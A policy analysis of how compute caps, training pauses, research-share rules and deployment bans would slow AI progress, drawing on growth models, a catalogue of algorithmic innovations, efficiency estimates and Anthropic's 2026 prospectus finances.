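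This result holds only if a given percentage increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in training compute. A single slope fitted most of the variation across about four orders of magnitude, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, which seems right given that they tested only two families.

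The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and then more slowly. Under this projection, AI systems complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute growth continues at its old rate. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slow period. If the levelling-off is real, the delays are longer, and one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

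Whitfill and colleagues also checked what happens if human researchers contribute to better methods. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth entirely would eventually leave about a tenth of the original pace, all of it due to hiring. This effect is much larger than the simulations show for the first few years, partly because Whitfill and colleagues describe the long-run growth rate.

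Their model assumes there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research keep accelerating progress without additional compute. This is the model's most doubtful assumption for 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, far shorter than seven months. If growth in research compute did not speed up to match, something else is contributing, and AI's own work on AI research is an obvious candidate.

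The forecast is still useful for estimating how lost revenue might affect progress. A developer whose sales fell after a sector ban would probably keep its chips and order fewer new ones. If its research compute then grew at half the usual rate for two years, its later models would arrive about a year late under the proportional rule. A tenfold cut in research compute better represents a strict training cap.

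### Reserving chips for customers and safety research

A government could limit the share of compute that goes to research instead of setting an absolute cap. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers devote at least 70% of their compute to external inference and at least 25% to safety research whose results they publish, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on them, so it models the rule as a 90% minimum for external inference.

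The publication requirement exists because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that used the reserved chips to improve its models would have to publish the results, so its competitors would benefit from work it had paid for. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be harmless if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it once the arrangement worked. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by outside AI systems. Otherwise a developer could have an outside company generate training data on the compute reserved for customers, then buy that data.

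The economist Gan (2026) models a very similar rule in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the period from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, with half of all compute going to capability research, this period lasts 18 months. Under the rule, 25% of compute goes to safety research, 7.7% to capability research and the rest to customers, and the period lasts 30 months.

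Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so cutting the research share from 50% to 7.7% makes research about 2.5 times slower for a given model and stock of chips. The whole period is only 1.7 times as long because total compute doubles every six months, and 7.7% of a much larger stock soon exceeds the research compute the developer had before the cut. With the same formula, the period would last about 28 months at a research share of 10%, which matches the AI Futures Project's assumption about safety research, and about 33 months at a share of 5%.

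Going from 50% to 5% is a tenfold cut, and its effect differs from the factor of about six partly because compute keeps growing in Gan's model but stops growing in the simulations behind that factor. Continued growth is more realistic for a rule about shares. But Gan has no separate equation for training runs, so a developer with few chips loses only research speed, which probably makes the delay too short. Gan acknowledges that a developer held to a fixed share can also buy more chips to restore its speed, but neither model includes this response.

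A constant share also slows progress unevenly. The AI Futures Project expects most of the extra time to come while capabilities are still relatively low. A regulator who wanted a longer delay just before the most powerful systems would have to tighten the shares over time. The group proposes adjusting them as officials measure how fast capabilities grow.

### The end of a pause

A pause delays later capabilities by less than its own length if compute keeps growing while it lasts. Gan derives an exact equation for this. Let t be the date at which a capability would have arrived without the pause, and t′ the date at which it arrives with it. The pause starts at date z and lasts for a time d. Then

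e^(γt′) = e^(γt) + e^(γz) × (e^(γd) − 1)

where γ is the growth rate of research capacity, which is compute after allowing for diminishing returns. Each capability requires a certain amount of accumulated research. The last term is the research the developer missed, and it has to make that up later, with more chips.

If a six-month pause starts now, compute triples every year, and research speeds up in proportion, the equation for a capability due in one year becomes 3^t′ = 3 + 3^0.5 − 1, or about 3.73. The solution is t′ = 1.2 years, so the pause delays the capability by about 2.4 months. A capability due in two years arrives less than one month late.

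The missed research would have taken about eight months on the chips the developer had when the pause began. A year later, the developer has more than three times as many chips and makes up the shortfall in 2.4 months. Capabilities that were about to arrive when the pause began still arrive the full six months late.

Assuming proportional returns is optimistic, because ten times the chips seldom produce ten times the research. Under Gan's own assumption of square-root returns, the remaining delays are 3.7 and 2.2 months. More of the delay also remains if compute grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because larger projects take longer to prepare and investors prefer to scale up in steps. The table includes a case in which compute only doubles each year.

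| Six-month pause starting now | Delay for a capability due in one year | Delay for a capability due in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute triples yearly, proportional returns | 2.4 months | 0.9 months |
| Compute triples yearly, square-root returns | 3.7 months | 2.2 months |
| Compute doubles yearly, proportional returns | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Compute doubles yearly, square-root returns | 4.3 months | 3.1 months |
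| Compute stops growing during the pause | 6 months | 6 months |

In Gan's main scenario, where compute doubles every six months, a twelve-month pause at the start of the 18-month period delays the period's end by only 5.2 months.

In the last row of the table, hardware stops growing too. When the pause ends, the developer has the same chips as at the start and follows its old path a full six months late. A government could approximate this by combining a pause on training with a national moratorium on data centres. It would also have to prevent chipmakers from stockpiling chips and delivering them all at once when the restrictions ended.

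If a government pauses training but lets developers keep selling existing models, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act apparently would, the revenue pays for new chips and developers come out of the pause with far more compute. Developers can afford fewer chips if the government also restricts deployment during the pause, so they recover more slowly. A deployment restriction that did little by itself could therefore make a training pause more effective.

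### Disagreement about the rebound

Gan's equation assumes that a developer resumes where it stopped and loses only the research time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simpler views of what happens after a pause on larger training runs. In the first, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers jump back to it as soon as they may train larger models again. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays it by a year. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie between the two but does not say where.

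One way to illustrate the disagreement is to ask how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if it had been trained in 2018 with the same amount of compute. If it would have been nearly as good, compute was what held developers back, and they could catch up quickly after a pause. If it would have been much worse, developers needed the experience and methods they gained between 2018 and GPT-4.

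AI Impacts gives good reasons to doubt a full recovery. A training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a developer that had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and research tools, and a developer loses some of these benefits while it waits. Gan's equation omits these effects and leaves the growth of compute unchanged by the pause.

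Other omissions point the other way. During most pauses, staff would build up a stock of untested ideas. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* discusses this danger in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Forethought argues that if the deal broke down after compute had accumulated, the race that followed would be much faster than one without any deal. It says methods would accumulate too. Companies would publish new algorithms and a joint body would forbid the dangerous ones, so anyone who left the agreement could use all of them almost at once.

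*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's writers, defends letting compute grow during a coordinated slowdown, provided that the countries prepare for the deal to fail. They would prepare through mutually assured compute destruction, a scheme meant to make it easier to limit compute if that happens. The AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could lead to very fast progress after an international agreement ends, but considers this less of a problem for a pause in one country, which would be shorter.

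*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a calibrated example in which a follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to reach a leader that has stopped. If both countries pause for 24 months while compute grows, a follower that then breaks the agreement needs only 5.74 months to reach the same point.

Progress can be faster after a pause and still reach a given capability later than it would have without one. In Gan's catch-up equation, t′ is always later than t, however quickly compute grows, because the developer starts from the same stock of chips it would have had anyway and has to make up the missed research. A pause could bring a capability forward only if it led developers to gather chips or ideas faster than they otherwise would have. Plan A's critics may be right that the final steps would be dangerously fast, but those steps could still come years later than in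 an unrestricted race.

The rebound also depends on how the pause ends. AI Impacts expects rapid catch-up only if a limit disappears suddenly or developers find a way around it. A cap that rises every year on a published schedule would release the accumulated compute gradually, while a pause that ended with a court ruling, a change of president or the expiry of an emergency order would release it all at once.

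### Parameters that rest on opinion

The AI Futures Project's developers estimated how research effort responds to experiment compute by polling AI researchers. In their model, ten times the experiment compute increases research effort about 2.5 times. With b = 1, applying that estimate in reverse gives a slowdown factor of five for a tenfold cut in compute. Researchers know their own work, but few have lost nine tenths of their chips, and their judgment about a small change may not hold for one that large. Most of the uncertainty about N in the simulations comes from another parameter, the current rate of software progress, which researchers infer from records of past models.

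Gan's numbers depend even more on opinion. The AI Futures Project offered the 18-month period and the follower's lag in a worked example, and Gan assumed the square-root returns. Gan describes these inputs as judgments, not estimates. The catch-up equation holds for any growth rate, so a reader who distrusts the inputs can use others.

Whitfill and colleagues rely more on measurement, but their compute series covers only OpenAI, and they had to guess which chips it used and how fully it used them to convert dollars into operations. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well research labour can replace research compute, but its data cover just four laboratories from 2014 to 2024. Staff and compute grew together at these laboratories, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

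The models take a restriction as given and assume that developers obey it. They do not predict whether a capped developer would hide compute, design its experiments differently or turn to research that needs fewer chips. They also treat a better method as equally useful at every scale, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some innovations may help only in larger training runs. If many do, a cap on training compute would slow software progress further, even if researchers kept all their chips for experiments. Epoch AI calls the evidence for this bottleneck shaky and sees plausible ways for automated researchers to overcome it.

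## Records of algorithmic progress under limited compute

The growth models assume that the discovery of better methods depends on compute for experiments. Published research allows a partial check of this assumption, because papers often describe the experiments behind a method and the hardware used. If important methods came out of small experiments, a cap on large training runs would do little to slow the search for new ones.

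### The compute behind 36 methods

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made the first measurement of this kind. He started from two open models whose developers had described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and listed 36 pretraining innovations used in them or their predecessors. These include the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, and methods for splitting text into units, storing numbers with fewer digits and spreading a training run over many chips.

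For each method, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. He also recorded how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine other methods took a negligible number of operations because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of these still need a lot of hardware for a short time. One technique for splitting a model across chips took the equivalent of about 480 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

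Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under various caps. The counts below follow from his list.

| Cap on the operations behind one method | Methods that fit, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 18 |
| 10^22 | 24 |
| 10^23 | 29 |
| 4 × 10^23 | 36 |

A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the methods. Barnett estimates that a limit of eight H100s would have done the same. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He adds that his method overstates their effect, because researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that suit small models.

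The 2026 bills use thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations, far above anything in the table. The published experiments behind all 36 methods used about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in total, a twenty-fifth of what Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

The hardware result is weaker. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 methods, and 13 or 14 of those fit within eight H100s. The share of all 36 that fit is probably lower, because six of the seven methods that took the most operations have no hardware figure. The two kinds of cap also exclude different methods, so a government that imposed both, at 10^21 operations and eight H100s, would have allowed only ten to twelve of the 36.

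Compute requirements also rose sharply over time, which the averages don't show. Among methods that needed more than negligible compute, the operations required grew 2.5-fold a year and the hardware capacity 2.1-fold. The cost per operation fell only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more. All eight methods from 2024 took at least 10^21 operations, and five took more than 10^23. If the trend continues, the median method will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s in 2028, and 10^25 operations around 2030. Barnett accepts that caps at the 2028 levels might slow progress.

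### Failed experiments and tests at scale

Papers seldom report failed experiments, so Barnett calls his figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, though not on the compute they needed. The unreported part may be large, since OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute on work other than the final training runs of released models. The catalogue also omits anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret.

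It also mostly leaves out later work to confirm that a method keeps its value in larger models, which many methods fail to do. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on innovations that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. DeepSeek's engineers ran their own test of fill-in-the-middle, a training technique in which a model learns to complete gaps in a text, and used more compute than the researchers who had introduced it.

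Other methods look useless until models are large. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mainly on models too small to run short of memory, and its value became clear only later. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago also took three methods that help at any scale, added them to a small version of GPT-2, and got the same performance with 3.5 times less compute. They estimate that the transformer reduces compute by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains to methods that depend on scale, and argues that developers need a lot of compute to find and validate them.

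Barnett's catalogue supports only part of that argument. The transformer helps most in large models, but its inventors needed just eight chips to develop it. Josephson says almost all the scale-dependent advances his team found were the transformer and its derivatives. More recent advances took more compute. Josephson credits DeepSeek-V3's efficiency partly to a design that activates only some of the model's parts for each word and to a memory-saving form of attention. In Barnett's list, DeepSeek's versions of these took more than 10^23 operations each.

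Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments now come close to the size of a frontier run. Josephson replies that "small" at a leading laboratory now means dozens or hundreds of H100s. That may be right, but a cap of 10^25 operations per run would still permit such experiments, because a hundred H100s perform at most about 2.6 × 10^23 operations in a month. The cap would prevent only the final test in a frontier-size model. Developers would then adopt some methods that later disappoint and miss a few that need very large models, but neither problem seems likely to stop the search for better algorithms.

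### Gains that only larger runs deliver

A cap on training compute could slow measured algorithmic progress even if it prevented no discoveries. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, the architecture that preceded them. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, so some of the apparent progress from new ideas may come from using an old idea with more compute.

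Gundlach and colleagues find that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they can reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale and extrapolated to 2023 compute levels. For small models, all the gains from 2012 to 2023 total less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

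The slowdown factor of 2.3 to 2.5 for a freeze on training compute assumes that methods keep improving threefold a year. If that rate fell to 1.5-fold once training runs stopped growing, the factor would be between six and seven.

The higher figure is probably an overestimate. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation to 10^23 heroic. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks explain much of recent progress. Companies now filter their data heavily and have AI models write some of it. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over about a year in which training compute hardly grew, and better data explains that more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

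### Where the record and the growth models disagree

Barnett's record and the growth models both indicate that better methods take increasing resources to find, but they differ on how researchers would respond to having less compute. Whitfill and colleagues model progress in methods as depending only on experiment compute, while Barnett expects researchers to adapt.

Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of cap each assumes. Barnett compares each method with the cap separately, whereas the growth models reduce all experiments together. Under one of his example caps, 10^21 operations a month for each developer, one developer could repeat the published experiments behind the half of the catalogue that needed less compute in under three months. The other half would take more than 120 years.

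A cap on the size of individual training runs should therefore have little effect on the search for methods for at least the next few years, while a deep cut in total research compute should slow it considerably. The exact slowdown cannot be estimated from either source, because the methods in the catalogue come from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of compute.

### How fast efficiency improves

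Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about threefold to 60-fold. The most widely used estimate, threefold, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate about threefold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get a central estimate of six. They combine the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score C and assume that

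C = k × log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much additional compute helps, and b is the quality of a developer's methods and data. To estimate k, they compare models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, since models in one generation share the same training recipe. The average is 0.168. With that value, b rises by 0.297 a year at the frontier, so the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

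The same figures give another estimate of how much a compute freeze would slow progress. Frontier models gain about 0.55 points a year, of which 0.3 come from methods and data, so progress would be about 1.8 times slower if compute stopped growing. The range of 0.1 to 0.5 points for methods and data gives a slowdown of 1.1 to 5.5 times. Most of this uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from four models per generation. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold yearly efficiency gain, and Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain.

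The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. For each of several capability levels, the analysis measures how fast the record for least training compute fell among models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level. The median across levels is a 16-fold drop per year, and a subjectively weighted average is 60-fold. MIRI expects about 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

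The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and types of training. The higher ones include post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. Developers may also tune newer models to benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

The largest difference is between catching up to the frontier and advancing it. MIRI measures how little compute a developer needs to match a capability that someone else already has. Such a developer can save a lot of compute by training on the stronger model's outputs. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. This method requires a stronger model, so if a cap prevents everyone from training one, developers can't use the method to reach the next level of capability, and the lower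 estimates are a better guide.

### How long a fixed threshold lasts

If a dangerous capability takes 10^27 operations to train today and a government caps training runs at 10^25, the cap will stop preventing that capability once training methods are 100 times more efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, that takes ln(100)/ln(g) years.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years until 10^25 operations are enough |
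|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*; Whitfill and colleagues | 3 | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10 | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.1 |

If the gain fell to 1.5-fold a year under the cap, the threshold would last more than eleven years. The lower rows apply mainly when someone trained a model with the capability before the cap began and others can learn from it.

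To keep the capability equally far out of reach, the regulator has to lower the cap as fast as methods improve. If methods become six times more efficient each year, a cap of 10^25 has to fall to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year, 2.8 × 10^23 after two and 4.6 × 10^22 after three. Each reduction covers more harmless models and smaller data centres, and brings the cap closer to the size of ordinary experiments. After three years, the cap would be lower than the compute behind several of the methods in Barnett's catalogue, and from then on it would directly slow the search for new methods. A law that only lets the regulator raise the threshold, such as the July text of the FRONTIER Act, rules out these reductions.

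In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how long governments could maintain an international agreement that bans training above a threshold, gathers AI chips in monitored data centres and lets people keep using existing models. He gives no number of years, but he thinks governments would probably also have to restrict research on better methods to hold back progress for more than a few months.

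A margin of a few months fits a cap set just below the dangerous level, but seems too short for one set a hundredfold below it. If the capability takes twice as much compute as the cap allows, the margin lasts about two months when algorithmic efficiency improves 60-fold a year, and less than eight months when it improves threefold. Governments don't know in advance how much compute a dangerous capability will take, so they can't be sure how much margin they have.

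Barnett argues that enforcement would eventually become impossible, for example if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. A card that sustained 10^14 operations per second would perform about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If methods improved 60-fold each year, a capability that takes 10^27 operations to train today would come within the card's reach after about three years. It would take about seven years if they improved sixfold each year, and eleven or twelve if they improved threefold. These dates assume that methods can improve more than 300,000-fold in total, and nobody knows whether they can. The dates would be later if Gundlach and colleagues are right that small runs benefit least from new methods.

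Restrictions on research would be difficult to enforce. Barnett suggests tracking the relatively few people who can advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly about their work. That would help much less once AI systems could do the research. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so a government that waits cannot recover the margin it loses.

### Progress without new training

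A ban on training keeps the models the same, but people can still get better results from them. They can let a model reason for longer before it answers or make several attempts at a problem. They can also run it in better agent software, which gives it tools such as a web browser and feeds the results back to it. Suppose a model solves half of a set of programming tasks in one attempt, and an automatic test reliably recognises correct solutions. It would solve 75% of the tasks with two independent attempts and 94% with four, at up to four times the cost. Real gains are smaller because a model often repeats its mistakes.

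Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did as well on some science and mathematics tests as non-reasoning models would with about ten times as much training compute. Developers had to train these models to reason, so a moratorium that covers fine-tuning would prevent another gain of that kind, but people could still run existing reasoning models for longer.

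Rules that count training compute can miss what a model gains from reasoning at run time. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that the EU AI Act presumes a model to be a systemic risk above 10^25 operations of cumulative training compute, a threshold that may not capture these gains. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, says the move to run-time reasoning made the threshold confusing soon after legislators added it. He thinks SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, would have had similar trouble classifying today's leading models.

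The forum post *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us* lists what could still improve if frontier training stopped: light fine-tuning, agent software, the interfaces that connect models to other programs, and the way companies organise work around AI. Agent software is ordinary code, so inspectors who count chips would not notice improvements to it.

Developers also need compute to test these improvements. They have to run each new version on many tasks, and long tasks use a lot of compute, but still much less than training. A model with 100 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for each step) needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to process one token, which is a word or part of a word. A test on 1,000 tasks of a million tokens each therefore takes about 2 × 10^20 operations, a fifty-thousandth of a training run of 10^25 operations. Testing takes much more compute if a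 developer searches through thousands of versions, and a cut in total compute would slow that search. A moratorium on training alone would speed it up by freeing chips for testing and for longer reasoning.

The compute needed to run models limits how widely the gains from longer reasoning can spread. Training a better model uses compute once, but longer reasoning uses more on every task, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips can't give every customer ten times as much reasoning. It could still give that much to its own researchers, which matters more for the internal frontier.

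Nobody has measured how far existing models could improve in this way, and some agent software may need more capable models before it works well. If these sources supplied a fifth of the ordinary pace of progress, a one-year moratorium on training would delay later capabilities by just under ten months instead of twelve, provided software written for the old models also helped the new ones.

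## Company accounts: how lost sales would reach the research budget

A developer loses customers as soon as its deployment is restricted, but its research shrinks only after several further steps. It loses cash, investors lower their expectations, it orders fewer data centres, and some years later its researchers have fewer chips than they would otherwise have had. How much lost sales reduce research depends on how much of that research customers pay for, how much cash the developer holds, and how far ahead it has bought its hardware. The best source on all three is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale, together with its amendments.

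### Who pays for research

Anthropic's sales covered about a third of its operating costs in 2025 and nearly all of them in 2026. The table's figures come from *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026) and, for the third quarter of 2026, from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of operating costs covered by revenue | Status |
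|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.55 billion | 7% | Audited |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% | Audited |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% | Audited |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% | Company-stated, unaudited |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | 97% | Company-stated, unaudited |

Headlines reported a far larger loss, about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Roughly $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge that grew because the company's valuation rose, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). This charge took no money from research.

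The change is even clearer for research alone. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 2% of its revenue after paying for customers' computing, partner fees and marketing in the first half of 2025, and 66% a year later. That left about $20 million for research in the first half of 2025 and $10.7 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that research and development cost $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier. It describes this as computing and infrastructure costs, but the company's whole compute bill was $8.95 billion, so the figure probably includes salaries. Customers therefore paid for about 1% of Anthropic's research in early 2025 and at least 93% in early 2026, even if the whole operating loss came from research.

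Cunningham and colleagues caution that budgets depend mostly on investors' expectations, which fits Anthropic in 2025 better than in 2026. Investors' money now funds expansion and a very large reserve. Zvi points out that by June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had about $131.7 billion. In November it went public in an $81.3 billion share sale, and business partners bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Some of the public money went to existing shareholders. Before raising the price and number of shares, Anthropic expected to receive $84.6 billion after fees. Adding that to the June balance gives a reserve of about $216 billion.

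OpenAI has filed only confidentially to go public, so outsiders have no comparable accounts. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's yearly compute spending at around $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. In 2026 it estimated that OpenAI had split its 2025 compute evenly between research and customers, which would put research at $6 billion to $7 billion of the $13 billion. These outside estimates don't show how much of its research OpenAI paid for from sales.

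Google and Meta can fund AI research from advertising revenue, so a deployment restriction would strain their finances less than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. But even the large technology companies have started to need outside money. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and that SpaceX has arranged a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers. Both figures are for financing, not annual capital spending.

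### From lost customers to lost cash

Sales could disappear within weeks. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn notes that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than three months' revenue. Five customers supply about a quarter of revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), so a sector ban that hit one of the biggest buyers could do more damage than the size of the sector suggests.

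Anthropic's costs would fall much less than its sales, because it owes most of its compute payments whether or not anyone uses the chips. Partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue in early 2026. Even if those expenses fell in proportion to sales, each lost dollar of sales would leave Anthropic about 81 cents worse off.

In October 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year. Anthropic calculates this run rate by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adding monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). At that rate, the company would lose about $4 billion a year from an identity check that cut sales by 5%, and about $12 billion from a sector ban that cut them by 15%.

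Those percentages are assumptions, but the first has some basis in fact. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. These customers probably include other AI companies that train their models on Claude's answers. An identity check would turn away some of them and miss those with convincing false papers. It could also slow rivals who copy, without affecting the developer they copy from.

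Both losses look small beside Anthropic's growth. Its run rate rose by $10 billion in October, or about 14%, close to the monthly pace of the third quarter. At that pace, Anthropic would make up a 5% loss in under two weeks and a 15% loss in about five weeks, or sooner if waiting customers took up the freed compute. Growth like this can't continue for long, and Anthropic expects it to slow. The same percentage loss would matter more to a developer with spare chips and flat sales.

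If new releases were banned, developers could still sell their existing models, and sales would depend on how quickly customers tired of them. Khaleej Times cites data from Ramp, a corporate expense company, in which OpenAI's newest flagship model accounted for about 13% of business spending on AI and Anthropic's Claude Fable for about 8%. Zvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to stronger competing models. If the ban covered every developer, customers would have less reason to switch. Some might still move to open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves.

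### How investors would react

Investors respond to the sales they expect many years ahead, so their reaction can be much larger than the immediate loss. The November share sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, including stock options, more than 18 times its October run rate. A few weeks earlier, some current and prospective investors had cut their valuation from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times. They did so after the company disclosed some financial details at an investor event, and no new law was involved. Anthropic still sold more shares than planned, at a price above its original range.

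How long investors expect a restriction to last matters as much as how strict it is. If they discount future profits at 10% a year, a one-year total ban that delayed all later profits by a year would reduce Anthropic's value by about 9%. Anthropic would also owe a year's compute bills without any sales to pay them. Those bills come to $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, or about another 5% of its value. A permanent sector ban that took 15% of sales would reduce its value by 15% if all costs shrank in proportion, and by more if they didn't. The two bans could therefore discourage investment about equally.

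Investors can't know for certain whether a ban will be temporary or permanent. A government might call a ban temporary and renew it every 90 days, or pass a permanent one that the next government repeals.

If only the developer's home country banned deployment, the developer could use the freed chips to serve customers abroad. It would then keep much of its revenue, and its researchers would gain little compute. This assumes that foreign customers would buy that much more service at current prices and that the home government would allow the exports. A ban in all large markets would prevent this. Investors might also treat a home ban as a sign that other governments would follow.

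A deployment ban could slow investment even if investors stayed optimistic. If they fund compute in steps, as Epoch AI argues, they wait to see the returns from one step before paying for the next, and a ban would leave them with no returns to assess. The argument predates Anthropic's recent contracts, which suggest that companies will now commit enormous sums well before they see returns. But it may still apply to the next round of spending, especially after a disaster.

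### Why ordered hardware still arrives

By November 2026 Anthropic had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half is due by the end of 2030, and some payments run to 2045. Anthropic expects to spend another $150 billion to $175 billion for which it has no fixed dollar commitment. Press totals from October are lower because the first public filing left the sum blank.

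Most of these contracts would remain in force under a ban. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, that about 80% of the $518 billion committed at that time was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. These terms strengthen the freed-compute effect, because a developer that has to pay for its chips anyway can give them to researchers at little extra cost.

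Epoch AI estimates that a developer waits about half a year for a large purchase of chips, one to two years for a new data centre, and two to three years for a very large one that needs new power plants. A new chip factory takes four to five years. If investors refused to fund a very large data centre at the start of 2027, researchers would first notice the missing computing power in 2029 or 2030.

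The same lag applies after a restriction ends. Orders not placed during a one-year ban would leave a gap two or three years later, even if customers had returned long before then. An official who watched only the year of the ban might see research speed up and conclude that the ban had never slowed it. Developers can sometimes rebuild faster. xAI, for example, finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

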